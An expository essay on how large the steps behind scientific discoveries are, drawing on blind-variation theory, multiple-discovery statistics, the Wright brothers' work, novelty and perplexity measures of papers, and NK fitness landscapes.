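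A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That product rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The program uses the pattern in each result to choose the next step, which Campbell said blind attempts do not do.

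In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon reported giving the planetary figures to 14 people without telling them what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law, using rules much like BACON's. That success rate corresponds to less than two bits of surprisal. But Qin and Simon had already chosen the two columns of figures and told people to look for a law connecting them. Kepler had to decide for himself to compare these quantities, and neither BACON nor the experiment measures how likely that was.

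KEKADA, a 1988 program by Deepak Kulkarni and Simon, comes closer to laboratory work. It models how Hans Krebs discovered in 1932 the cycle of reactions by which the liver makes urea, and is based on his notebooks and interviews with him. Krebs and Kurt Henseleit were adding various substances to slices of liver and measuring the urea produced. When they added ammonia and the amino acid ornithine together, the output rose far more than they expected. When KEKADA meets a surprise like this, one of its rules makes the result its new problem, and it then proposes experiments to find out how far the effect extends and what causes it. Using such rules, the program reached the conclusion that the liver uses ornithine and then regenerates it, by much the same route as Krebs.

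### What would decide between them

An earlier program of Simon's, the Logic Theorist, kept any change that made a formula look more like the target theorem. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes Campbell's reply to Simon that such a rule is a partial truth that someone has already discovered. The rule narrows the search, but the new discovery still has to come from blind attempts within the narrower space. The program will also miss any roundabout proof that first makes the formula look less like the target. Stein and Lipton (1989) add that many of the heuristics scientists use are themselves products of earlier blind variation and selection.

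That may be true, but whether a step was surprising depends on what guided the scientist at the time, not on how earlier generations acquired that guidance.

In his replies to Weisberg, Simonton says that the blind-variation theory never denied the value of expertise, and that it concerns what people do when their expertise is not enough. He counts heuristic search, analogy and even Weisberg's "ordinary thinking" as ways of producing blind variations, since none of them guarantees success. An idea can be partly guided and partly blind, and Simonton expects more guidance in the physical sciences than in the arts because scientists agree more about what works. He reports that he and Weisberg now differ less than before, which is probably right. But a theory broad enough to include its main rival makes few predictions about how large the steps will be.

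If creativity works by blind variation and selective retention, Simonton expects creative work to involve many useless attempts, with good and bad ideas in no particular order, and sometimes a return to an idea that the person had set aside. He found both useless attempts and returns to earlier ideas in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. He accepts that single cases prove little and proposes studying a large, representative sample of discoveries with good records from the time. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try, he says, the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity.

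The order of the attempts is better evidence of whether a search was blind than the number of failures, because people who follow heuristics also fail often. Attempts guided by knowledge should tend to improve as people learn from the errors in each one, while in a blind search later attempts should be no better on average than earlier ones.

The most direct test of whether a step was blind would be to ask other experts to rate the candidate ideas before anyone knows the results, so that hindsight cannot influence them. The step was blind if they rate the eventual winner no higher than the losers. If they favour it, their ratings show how much guidance was available. Krebs's work may well have included both kinds of step. Biochemists in 1931 would probably not have picked ornithine from the available amino acids, but once they had seen its effect on the liver slices, many might have chosen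 the same next experiment as Krebs.

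## Independent discovery and the case for incremental science

Experts have seldom rated the candidate ideas for a discovery before anyone knew which would work. A rough substitute for such ratings is the historical record of what sociologists of science call *multiples*, cases in which two or more people independently make the same discovery at about the same time. If three chemists independently arrive at the same result within a few years, that result was probably within reach of the chemistry of the time, even if each was lucky to find it.

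The Poisson formula, which describes how often a rare event happens when it has many chances to happen, shows roughly how strong this inference is. Let μ be the average number of people who would independently find a certain result in a given decade. The chance that two or more find it is 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ), which is 26% if μ is 1 and about 1 in 20,000 if μ is 0.01. So a historian who picks a discovery before learning that two people made it has good evidence that μ was not tiny.

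### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor. The best-known examples include the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray in 1876.

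The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He argued that *singletons*, the discoveries that only one person makes, are the cases that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his view that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his arguments was that Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished and other people later made them again. Another, which Brooke counts among the more plausible, was that scientists worry so much about priority because they know that someone else is close. On this view, many singletons would have been multiples, but scientists usually drop a project when they read that a rival has finished it.

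This argument is hard to refute, because any singleton can count as a multiple that never had time to happen. Merton called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", as Whitty (2014) notes in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*. Scientists' worries are also a poor guide to how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, asked 822 structural biologists how likely it was that a competitor would beat them between submitting a paper and publishing it. They answered 27% on average, but the true figure was about 3%.

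Critics also attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The historian Thomas Kuhn examined a standard example, the conservation of energy, and concluded that its supposed co-discoverers had found not one thing but various experimental and conceptual pieces, which others soon combined into the theory. His finding weakens the claim that several people could easily have reached the whole theory. It is more favourable to the idea that the theory came in pieces, each of which somebody was likely to find.

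Independent discovery is easier to identify in mathematics, because a theorem has an exact statement. Around 1980 Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman independently proved a conjecture that Bartel van der Waerden had posed in 1926, and both used the same inequality from geometry. Whitty points out that a weaker result had indicated how to proceed twenty years earlier. But in some fields a proof requires elaborate methods that few people can use. Whitty gives the example of a conjecture about colouring graphs that a doctoral student proved in 1998 with such methods, and thinks the chance of a simultaneous proof was very remote. The chance of independent discovery depends as much on how many people are equipped to take a step as on how natural the step is for them.

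### What chance alone predicts

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested in 1963 that multiples might need no explanation beyond chance. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Several men reach for some apples and none reach for others. The middle column below shows what the Poisson formula gives for an average of one man per apple, and the right-hand column shows the 264 multiples Merton had collected.

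| Number of discoverers | Predicted, per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not listed |
| One | 368 | not listed |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The model fits closely except for a few discoveries that far more people made than chance predicts. In the model, 632 of the thousand possible discoveries are made, and 264 of those, or 42%, are multiples, meaning more than one person makes them. Each person has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a given discovery, so a high rate of multiples can arise even when no individual was likely to make any particular one. Multiples are therefore evidence about the whole community, not about a single expert whom an AI system might imitate.

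Simonton fitted the same kind of model to a longer list of 579 multiples in the late 1970s and got the best fit with an average of about 0.8 discoverers per discovery. At that rate, people would miss 45% of the available discoveries, make 36% of them once and make 19% more than once. This seems to count against the view that discoveries are inevitable. If every discovery had a 99% chance of finding a discoverer, the average would have to be 4.6, and cases with four discoverers would outnumber cases with two. But the model doesn't account for scientists stopping when they read that someone else has the answer, which must remove many of the third and fourth discoverers from the record.

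A more basic problem is that the lists leave out discoveries made only once. Suppose there were three million possible discoveries, each with an average of 0.01 discoverers. Chance would then produce about 149 multiples, roughly the length of the 1922 list, and nearly 30,000 singletons. A historian who collected only the multiples could not tell from their number whether multiples were rare or normal. The many cases with three or more discoverers are evidence against this scenario, in which chance would probably produce no more than one such case, but these striking cases are also the most likely to be listed.

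### Measured rates

Later researchers have tried to count multiples among all discoveries in a field. Structural biology suits this well because scientists who work out a protein's structure must deposit it in a public database before they publish, and the deposit stays secret until publication. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams had deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before either result became public. In March 2013, for example, a team in California deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein, and a team in Leiden deposited an essentially identical one a week later. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

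The secret period usually lasts two to six months, so this figure leaves out rivals who were a year behind. Even so, a race in this field is modest evidence about discovery in general. The question is usually already known (the shape of a particular protein) and 91% of the answers come from X-ray crystallography, so two teams that choose the same protein will tend to get the same answer.

Other counts are similar or lower. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, which Clancy reviews in *How common is independent discovery?*, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If they were on average halfway through their projects, that implies about 2.5% per project. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6% of new technical terms that lasted (197 of 3,488) entered the literature through more than one paper in the same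 year, though some of those papers may share an author. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of US patents. Bikard's algorithm for finding "idea twins" has identified 10,927 pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite side by side. These pairs are useful for comparing twins with each other but not for estimating how common twins are, because the algorithm detects only papers with enough citations.

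The results for major inventions are very different. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for rival efforts that could plausibly have worked. Potter found such efforts for 105 of the inventions, and for 72, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys show almost all significant technologies were invented simultaneously or nearly so, but Potter's figures don't support so strong a claim. Potter also had to judge which efforts were independent, often from little evidence, and counted some inventions as multiples on the basis of an earlier written description.

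The most likely reason for the gap is that important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects draw the most competitors. In an earlier version of their work on scooping, proteins that two teams had solved at the same time earned 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other proteins. Clancy calculates how this affects an idea whose would-be discoverer gives up. If others have a 3% chance of finding it each year, there is a 54% chance that it is still undiscovered after twenty years. If they have a 10% chance each year, this falls to 12%.

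The discoveries most likely to be missed are therefore those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Periods when scientists could not communicate freely suggest that one research community can miss what another finds. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had already worked extensively on similar problems.

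### The aeroplane, step by step

It helps to follow one invention closely, because a count of discoverers shows little about the steps each of them took. Wilbur and Orville Wright left unusually full letters and diaries about their work on the airplane.

Much of the aeroplane's design was already in print when Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in May 1899 asking for reading on flight. A century earlier, George Cayley in England had proposed a machine with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion, instead of flapping wings that did both. In Germany, Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides in the 1890s and published tables of the lift that curved wings produce. Octave Chanute, an engineer in Chicago, had compiled a history of earlier attempts and built a biplane glider braced like a railway bridge, a structure the Wrights adopted. Work on motor cars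 had meanwhile made petrol engines much lighter.

Lilienthal steered by swinging his body, and he died in 1896 after his glider stalled. The Wrights decided that control was the main unsolved problem. Many others wanted a machine stable enough to more or less fly itself, but the brothers made bicycles, which stay upright only because the rider keeps correcting them. They needed a way to lift one wing and lower the other. In 1899, while idly twisting a cardboard box, Wilbur realized that they could do this by twisting the wings, and they tested the idea on a kite that summer. This was perhaps their least predictable step, but Matthew Boulton had patented hinged surfaces for the same purpose in Britain in 1868. The Wrights seem not to have known about them.

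Most of the Wright brothers' later steps were responses to problems. Their 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated, and Wilbur later recalled telling Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested many model wings, and found that a standard figure for air pressure was too high and that long, narrow wings worked better. The 1901 glider had also sometimes swung the wrong way in a turn, because the rising wing met more air resistance. The 1902 glider had the lift they wanted and a fixed tail to stop the swing, but the tail caused a new kind of sideslip. Orville suggested making the tail movable, and Wilbur suggested linking it to the wing controls.

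For the powered machine, the Wright brothers treated the propeller as a rotating wing, so their wind tunnel measurements applied to it too. Their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built a 12-horsepower engine in about six weeks. Their longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. They needed nearly two more years of work to stay in the air for over half an hour.

The kite, the gliders and the wind tunnel each gave the Wrights a result they could act on, and no step required them to guess the finished aeroplane. Yet competent people with the same literature did not all take the same path. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had far more money and had flown a steam-powered model in 1896. He enlarged it without learning to glide first, and the full-sized machine crashed twice in the autumn of 1903. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906, so someone would probably have built an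 aeroplane soon even without the Wrights. But Chanute had described their gliders to French enthusiasts in 1903, so the French successes were only partly independent. Hindsight also makes the move from bicycles to control seem more natural.

### Discoveries that nobody else was near

If Merton was right, discoveries that nobody else was close to making should be rare. The 2024 forum discussion *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* was a request for such cases, and its first example was Claude Shannon's theory of information, published in 1948. The closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist, was about twenty years old and lacked the central ideas. Alan Turing had used a related idea during the Second World War, a logarithmic unit for the weight of evidence, but he had not developed Shannon's theorems about communication.

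The replies in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* add several more:

- Georg Cantor founded set theory with a single paper in 1874.
- Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw microorganisms through lenses whose making he kept secret, and comparable microscopes did not become generally available until many years later.
- Barbara McClintock argued in the 1940s that some genes in maize change position, which most geneticists did not accept until the 1960s and 1970s.
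- Greek thinkers worked out that the Earth is a sphere, and on one historian's account everyone else who has known it learned it from them.

General relativity also has supporters. The structure of DNA does not, since Watson and Crick's competitors were probably a year behind at most.

Such claims are difficult to check, because people normally stop searching for a discovery once it is published. The exceptions are discoveries that people ignored. Évariste Galois died in 1832, and nobody matched his work on the symmetries of equations before it was published in 1846. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and several botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Mendel was therefore far ahead of his time, but his work made little difference to when biologists began to use the laws.

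A step can take a long time to happen without being hard. Two mathematicians independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations in 1979, but most of it was already in a book Camille Jordan published in 1870. According to Whitty, one explanation is that nobody thought the theorem worth pursuing until a later classification of groups gave it a use. Similarly, (Roughly) Daily quotes Brian Potter as saying that the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before Charles Townes combined them. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were working on the same device in Moscow at about the same time. Evidently, having the ingredients was not enough to make the step likely until something changed in the early 1950s.

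### Sudden jumps in technology

Large leaps might also show up in measures of performance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looked for points at which a technology suddenly ran far ahead of its past trend. It expressed each jump in years. For example, if a measure that normally gains two units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

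Across 38 trends, the group found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, caused by 63 separate events. Many of the earlier trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much. Only ten events clearly put a technology more than a hundred years ahead. These large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the average trend. The group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

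The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was one of the ten. It was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, but Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces the jump to gradual improvements. The Wrights' first aeroplane was about as fast as the liners of 1909. Aeroplanes then gained speed and range year by year, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole distance. Grace gives a similar account of intercontinental missiles. A rocket that coasts across an ocean has to travel very fast to reach the other side.

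Other jumps came from a decision to build something that few people had wanted. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and never filled its holds. In the First World War, the German army built a gun that could fire 25 miles into the air, mainly to frighten Parisians. Nuclear weapons are a better candidate for a break in knowledge. Chemical explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were then over two thousand times as powerful as the best of them. Physicists had discovered fission less than seven years earlier. Even here a threshold played a part, since a chain reaction can't produce an explosion below a minimum mass of material.

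The survey measures results, so it can also miss a surprising discovery whose effects were gradual. The discovery of penicillin, which cures syphilis, began with a chance observation of mould on a culture plate. Yet AI Impacts found no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

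## How surprising important papers were when they appeared

Trends in performance and lists of co-discoverers are weak evidence of how unexpected a finding was when it appeared. Researchers can estimate this without relying on anyone's memory by fitting a statistical model to the literature up to a certain date and calculating how improbable a later paper is under that model. A model with no data from after that date cannot have hindsight bias. But it is an imperfect substitute for a scientist of the time, because it includes far more literature than anyone could read and none of the unpublished results a working scientist would know.

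### Unusual combinations of sources

In an early large study, *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers in the Web of Science, an index of scholarly journals. For each publication year, they counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in a paper's reference list. They estimated how often each pair would appear by chance by shuffling the citation links between papers while keeping the number of citations each paper gave and received. A pair's z-score is the difference between the real count and the chance average, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a score of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a common partner, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, a rare one.

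The team gave each paper two scores. The median z-score of its journal pairs shows how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th percentile shows how unusual its less common pairs are. Fewer than 4% of papers had a median below zero, so nearly all relied mainly on familiar combinations.

The study defined a hit as a paper in the top 5% for citations eight years after publication. Of the papers that were more conventional than most but had some unusual pairs, 9.11% became hits, compared with 5.82% of those that were only conventional, 5.33% of those that only had unusual pairs, and 2.05% of those with neither trait. Hits were most common among papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality.

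A reference list doesn't show when the authors came across each source or whether it helped them, so we can't conclude from this pattern that discovery itself consists of many ordinary steps and one or two surprising ones. Even in the most successful group, more than 90% of papers were not hits.

### Forecasting next year's papers

A rare combination may still be predictable, so Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, built a model that uses data from earlier years to forecast combinations. They used nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They described each paper's content by its subject keywords and its context by the journals it cites.

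The model gives each keyword i a popularity rᵢ and a probability θᵢd of belonging to each hidden topic d. The expected number of papers that combine a given set of keywords is

λ = (Σ_d Π_i θᵢd) × Π_i rᵢ.

The first part is the probability that all the keywords belong to the same topic, and the second is the product of their popularities. Suppose there are two topics, chemistry and physiology. Two keywords that each have a 90% probability of belonging to chemistry share a topic with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If one of them instead has a 90% probability of belonging to physiology, the probability of a shared topic falls to 0.18. If all the keywords are equally popular, then under the model, the first pair should appear together about 4.6 times as often as the second.

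The model assigned a higher probability to a combination from a real biomedical paper than to a random one 98% of the time. Shi and Evans measured a paper's novelty by the surprisal of its combination. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 10% for citations among papers from the same year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising content were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising context were about four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both ways were hits.

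These effects are large, but they don't mean that most hits were very surprising. If the most surprising group made up 1% of all papers, for example, it would contain only about 5% of the hits. Papers that won Nobel Prizes in medicine had surprising content but a less surprising context than average. Shi and Evans think this is because disciplines give prizes to work within their own boundaries.

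They also found that authors who published far from their usual field were up to 3.5 times as likely as others to have a hit. This matters for the size of steps, because a method that surprises experts in one field may be routine in the field its authors came from. A base distribution that imitates a typical expert in the first field would give the step a low probability, while one that imitates the authors from outside might not.

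The forecast has two main weaknesses. Telling a real paper from a random set of keywords is much easier than predicting which papers will appear. The model also represents a paper as an unordered bag of keywords, so it does not capture how the paper combines its ideas.

### Perplexity as a measure of surprise

Language models can score how surprising a paper's text is. *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications* (Wang, 2024) presented an early version of this idea. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) applied it to the abstracts of more than two million papers. The study used five open models, and each scored only papers published after its training data ended.

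*Perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token, in bits. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to 3 bits, the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. One abstract in the study, about how liquids turn into glass, proposed a "distortions-sensitive" analysis. The model Llama-3-8B gave the token "distort" a probability of about two in a million there, which is a surprisal of 19 bits.

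To check whether perplexity matches human judgement, the researchers asked 11 scholars to name papers that had and had not surprised them. They also collected papers from year-end lists of notable research. The averages for Llama-3-8B were as follows.

| Group of papers | Average perplexity | Equivalent bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 9.19 | 3.20 |
| Named as unsurprising | 9.63 | 3.27 |
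| *Physics World* breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 | 3.46 |
| Retracted papers | 11.99 | 3.58 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News* findings of 2024 | 12.19 | 3.61 |
| *Nature*'s 10 for 2024 | 12.25 | 3.61 |
| Named as surprising | 13.20 | 3.72 |

The celebrated papers were more surprising than average, but not extremely so. A paper with the average surprise of any of the three year-end lists would rank between the top 18% and the top 25% of all papers. The values in the whole table span about half a bit per token.

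Across the literature, perplexity was only very weakly linked with quality. For 8,005 conference papers, its correlation with reviewers' ratings was as low as 0.03, depending on the model. Its correlation with the citation rate of the journal that published a paper was as low as 0.04, which would explain less than 0.2% of the variation. With so many papers, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers appeared more often in both the most and the least prestigious journals, but in the arts and humanities they appeared less often in the most prestigious ones.

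### Failures, citations and wording

Surprising papers also seem to fail more often. In the table, retracted papers are about as surprising as celebrated ones, so a high score doesn't distinguish the two. The true failure rate is probably higher than these studies suggest, because they include only published work. Suppose half of conventional projects lead to a paper, and 10% of those papers become hits. Suppose only a tenth of surprising projects lead to a paper, but 50% of those become hits. Surprising papers would then be five times as likely to be hits, even though both kinds of project have a 5% chance of producing one. Shi and Evans acknowledge that they could not test papers that peer reviewers had rejected.

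Citations are also a poor measure of importance. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025), in *Beyond Citations*, cite a survey of 9,000 academics in which more than half of cited papers had at most a minor influence on the people citing them. Papers can also influence later work without being cited. When Arts and colleagues traced new scientific words and phrases to the papers that introduced them, only a small minority of the later papers using a term cited its source. They propose counting the new terms a paper introduces and, later, the papers that reuse them. This measures ideas more directly, but it relies slightly on hindsight because it excludes terms that nobody used again.

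How long papers have had to collect citations also matters. Zhang and Evans found that the more perplexing papers in top journals received fewer citations at first, whereas the older papers in Shi and Evans's study had years to become known. According to *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026), some researchers expect moderately novel work to attract the most attention, partly because very novel work meets resistance.

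The most serious doubt about perplexity is that it may measure wording rather than ideas. *Modeling Diachronic Change in English Scientific Writing over 300+ Years* (Steuer, Krielke and colleagues, 2024) used the surprisal of language models to study how scientific English has changed, so the same quantity clearly responds to style. To test this, Zhang and Evans replaced up to ten words with synonyms in each of 1,000 abstracts, and perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation.

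That is only partly reassuring, because swapping a few words leaves an author's sentence structure and general style alone, and correlations of 0.03 are so small that modest differences in style could produce them. High-perplexity papers also used words such as "unprecedented" and "paradigm" more often, which may reflect how authors advertise their work as much as what they found. Review articles summarize existing knowledge, so they should be less surprising than original research. They were for three of the models, but for the fourth they were more surprising. But the papers that the scholars chose as surprising had clearly higher perplexity, so the measure probably captures some real novelty as well as style.

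### A surprising paper and a surprising step

Even a perfect measure of a paper's surprise would not show how large the steps behind it were. A model that knew only the starting point would assign the same probability to twelve successive one-in-ten steps as to a single one-in-a-trillion leap. The three studies are evidence against the idea that important papers are usually the most predictable next results in their field, but they can't distinguish a series of small steps from one large leap.

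Shi and Evans place the 1985 paper that introduced fura-2, a fluorescent dye that biologists use to measure calcium inside cells, in the 99th percentile of surprise for both content and context. But Roger Tsien, who co-wrote the paper, had published a molecule that binds calcium selectively in 1980, and then helped develop quin2, a fluorescent dye with a similar binding site. By 1985 quin2 was in wide use, and the new paper presented fura-2 as a much brighter successor. For someone in Tsien's laboratory, trying to improve quin2 was a natural next project, even if finding the right molecule was hard.

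The model's forecast also can't draw on what the authors learned during their work. A model given only the literature of 1931 would have to predict both Krebs's surprising result with ornithine and the conclusions he drew from it.

Authors also reorganize their work when they write it up. They usually leave out failed attempts and put the argument in an order readers can follow, which may not be the order in which they found it. The biologist Peter Medawar argued in 1963 that the standard scientific paper misrepresents the thinking that led to it. Many authors also try to make new work look familiar, so a paper can look more conventional than the work behind it. Uzzi and colleagues give the example of Darwin, who began *On the Origin of Species* with the well-known breeding of domestic animals. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite journals far more often when those journals resemble the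 one they are publishing in, probably in part to please reviewers.

A paper can also score low for surprise even if it contains a difficult step. The paper that introduced BLAST, a program for searching gene and protein databases, is one of the most cited ever, but its content is only in the 15th percentile for surprise. Its keywords could not reflect how hard the search method was to invent.

### Measuring the steps themselves

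To measure the steps, researchers would need records made during the work, such as laboratory notebooks, dated drafts or the version histories of code. These can preserve the order of the attempts and many of the dead ends. For each entry, a researcher could give a model the earlier entries and the literature of the time, then compute the probability it assigns to the next move. The largest surprisal in the record would then show whether the work contained a leap.

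The model could suggest a thousand next experiments, and experts could count how many amounted to the one the scientist did. This would avoid the wording problem, which would remain if the model scored the exact text of each entry. If ten of the suggestions matched, the step had a probability of about 1%, or a surprisal of between six and seven bits, however the scientist described it. A step that never appeared among the thousand would probably have a surprisal of more than eight bits, but the test could not show how much more.

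Measuring how surprising an older discovery was requires a model whose training text excludes later events. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to ignore later events does not reliably work, so several groups have trained models only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, and its measured surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

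The model still picked up some later information, such as the existence of the United Nations, probably because old books in its training data had modern introductions or wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks by asking models about events after their cutoff, since a correct answer suggests that the training data included later text.

Leaks make a discovery look less surprising than it was. A weak model can make it look more surprising, because it may assign a low probability to a step that any expert of the time would have taken. Models trained only on old text are still fairly weak. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, but commercial models did better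 when they had to write the answers. This makes steps harder to measure, because a model has to write well enough to suggest a thousand experiments without knowing what came later.

Records of successful projects would not be enough either. If failed projects contain just as many improbable steps, we can learn little about what made a discovery possible from finding such a step in a famous scientist's notebook. Failed projects are harder to study because people have less reason to keep the notebooks.

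## Advances that need several changes at once

Biologists can repeat an evolutionary experiment many times and record every step, including those in failed runs. Their results are relevant to problems like Simon's sound lock, where changes help only in combination and may be harmful individually. A searcher who keeps only changes that improve the current version will discard them.

### Fitness landscapes

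Biologists picture this problem with a *fitness landscape*. Each possible set of genes is a point on a map, and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. The height of a point is the fitness of an organism with those genes, roughly its expected number of offspring. According to Genes to Genomes, the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the picture in 1932 to accompany a theory of how species adapt. Natural selection tends to move a population uphill until it reaches a *local peak*, a point higher than all its neighbours. A much higher peak may exist elsewhere, but to get there the population has to cross a *valley*, where the intermediate steps are no better than the starting point. The same picture applies to a machine or a theory, as long as people can compare the current version with slight variants.

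In the 1980s the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the *NK model*, a family of artificial landscapes whose ruggedness the modeller can adjust. As *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) explains, a design in this model has N parts, each in one of two states. Each part's contribution to the design's fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. For each combination of those K + 1 states, the modeller draws the contribution at random from between 0 and 1. The design's fitness is the average of the N contributions.

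When K is zero, the parts are independent. A searcher can set each one to its better state without affecting the others, so the landscape has a single peak. A random design already has about half its parts in the better state, so reaching the peak takes about N/2 steps. When K is N − 1, every part depends on every other. Changing one part changes all the contributions, so the fitness of a design is unrelated to the fitness of its neighbours.

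The number of peaks in this second case follows from a short argument. A design has N neighbours, and it is a local peak if it is the best of the N + 1. Their fitnesses are independent random numbers, so each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best, and the chance that a given design is a peak is 1/(N + 1). There are 2ᴺ designs altogether, so

expected number of local peaks = 2ᴺ / (N + 1).

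With ten parts this is 1,024/11, or about 93 peaks, only one of which is the best design. With twenty parts it is about 50,000. For intermediate values of K, a design's chance of being a peak is harder to calculate, but *An analysis of NK and generalized NK landscapes* (2013) finds that the number of peaks rises steadily with K.

Stepwise improvement stops early on such a landscape. Suppose a searcher moves each time to a randomly chosen neighbour that is better than the current design. On average, the new design beats half of the designs that were better than the old one, so the share of neighbours that are better roughly halves with every step, and soon none are left. According to *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (2015), the average number of steps is about the natural logarithm of the number of parts. For a thousand parts that is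 about seven steps, compared with 500 if the parts were independent. A searcher who always moves to the best neighbour stops after about 1.7 steps on average, however many parts there are.

The peaks also get lower. With a hundred independent parts, the climb ends at a fitness of about 0.67, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With a hundred fully interdependent parts, every design's fitness is an average of a hundred random numbers, which is nearly always close to 0.5, so a typical local peak reaches only about 0.57. Kauffman called this decline a complexity catastrophe.

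Full interdependence is an extreme assumption, and large problems do not have to satisfy it. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) notes that if each part depends on a fixed number of others, the length of an uphill walk grows in proportion to the number of parts. A design with ten times as many parts then allows about ten times as many improvements before the searcher gets stuck.

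### The cost of crossing a valley

Suppose mutations A and B each occur once in a million births and are useful only together. The chance that both occur in the same birth is one in a trillion, the same as for the twelve-step sequence. If either mutation alone is fatal, the pair can arise only if both occur in the same birth.

If A alone reduces the number of offspring by only 1%, the odds improve. A newborn with A starts a line of descendants that will probably die out, but the line averages about 100 members, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. B could occur in any of them. The chance per birth of reaching the combination by this route is therefore a millionth, times 100, times a millionth, or one in ten billion. Similar calculations give the following approximate chances.

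| Effect of A alone | Chance per birth of a line that ends with both mutations |
|---|---|
| Fatal | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 10% fewer offspring | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1% fewer offspring | 1 in 10 billion |
| No effect, in a large population | 1 in 1 billion |

In a population with 100 million births per generation, the combination would arise about once in 10,000 generations if A were fatal and once in 100 generations if A reduced fitness by 1%. A research group gains in the same way by keeping an unpromising half of an idea long enough to make a hundred more attempts at the other half.

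Longer valleys are much harder to cross. In *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), the crossing rate contains the mutation probability raised to the power of the valley's length, so each extra harmful step divides the rate by something like a million in this example. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) describes the crossing itself as very rare but fast, because lines in the valley die out unless the next mutation comes soon. From outside, a chain of small steps through a valley would therefore look like a long period without progress followed by sudden success, and historians should be slow to take that pattern as evidence of a single leap.

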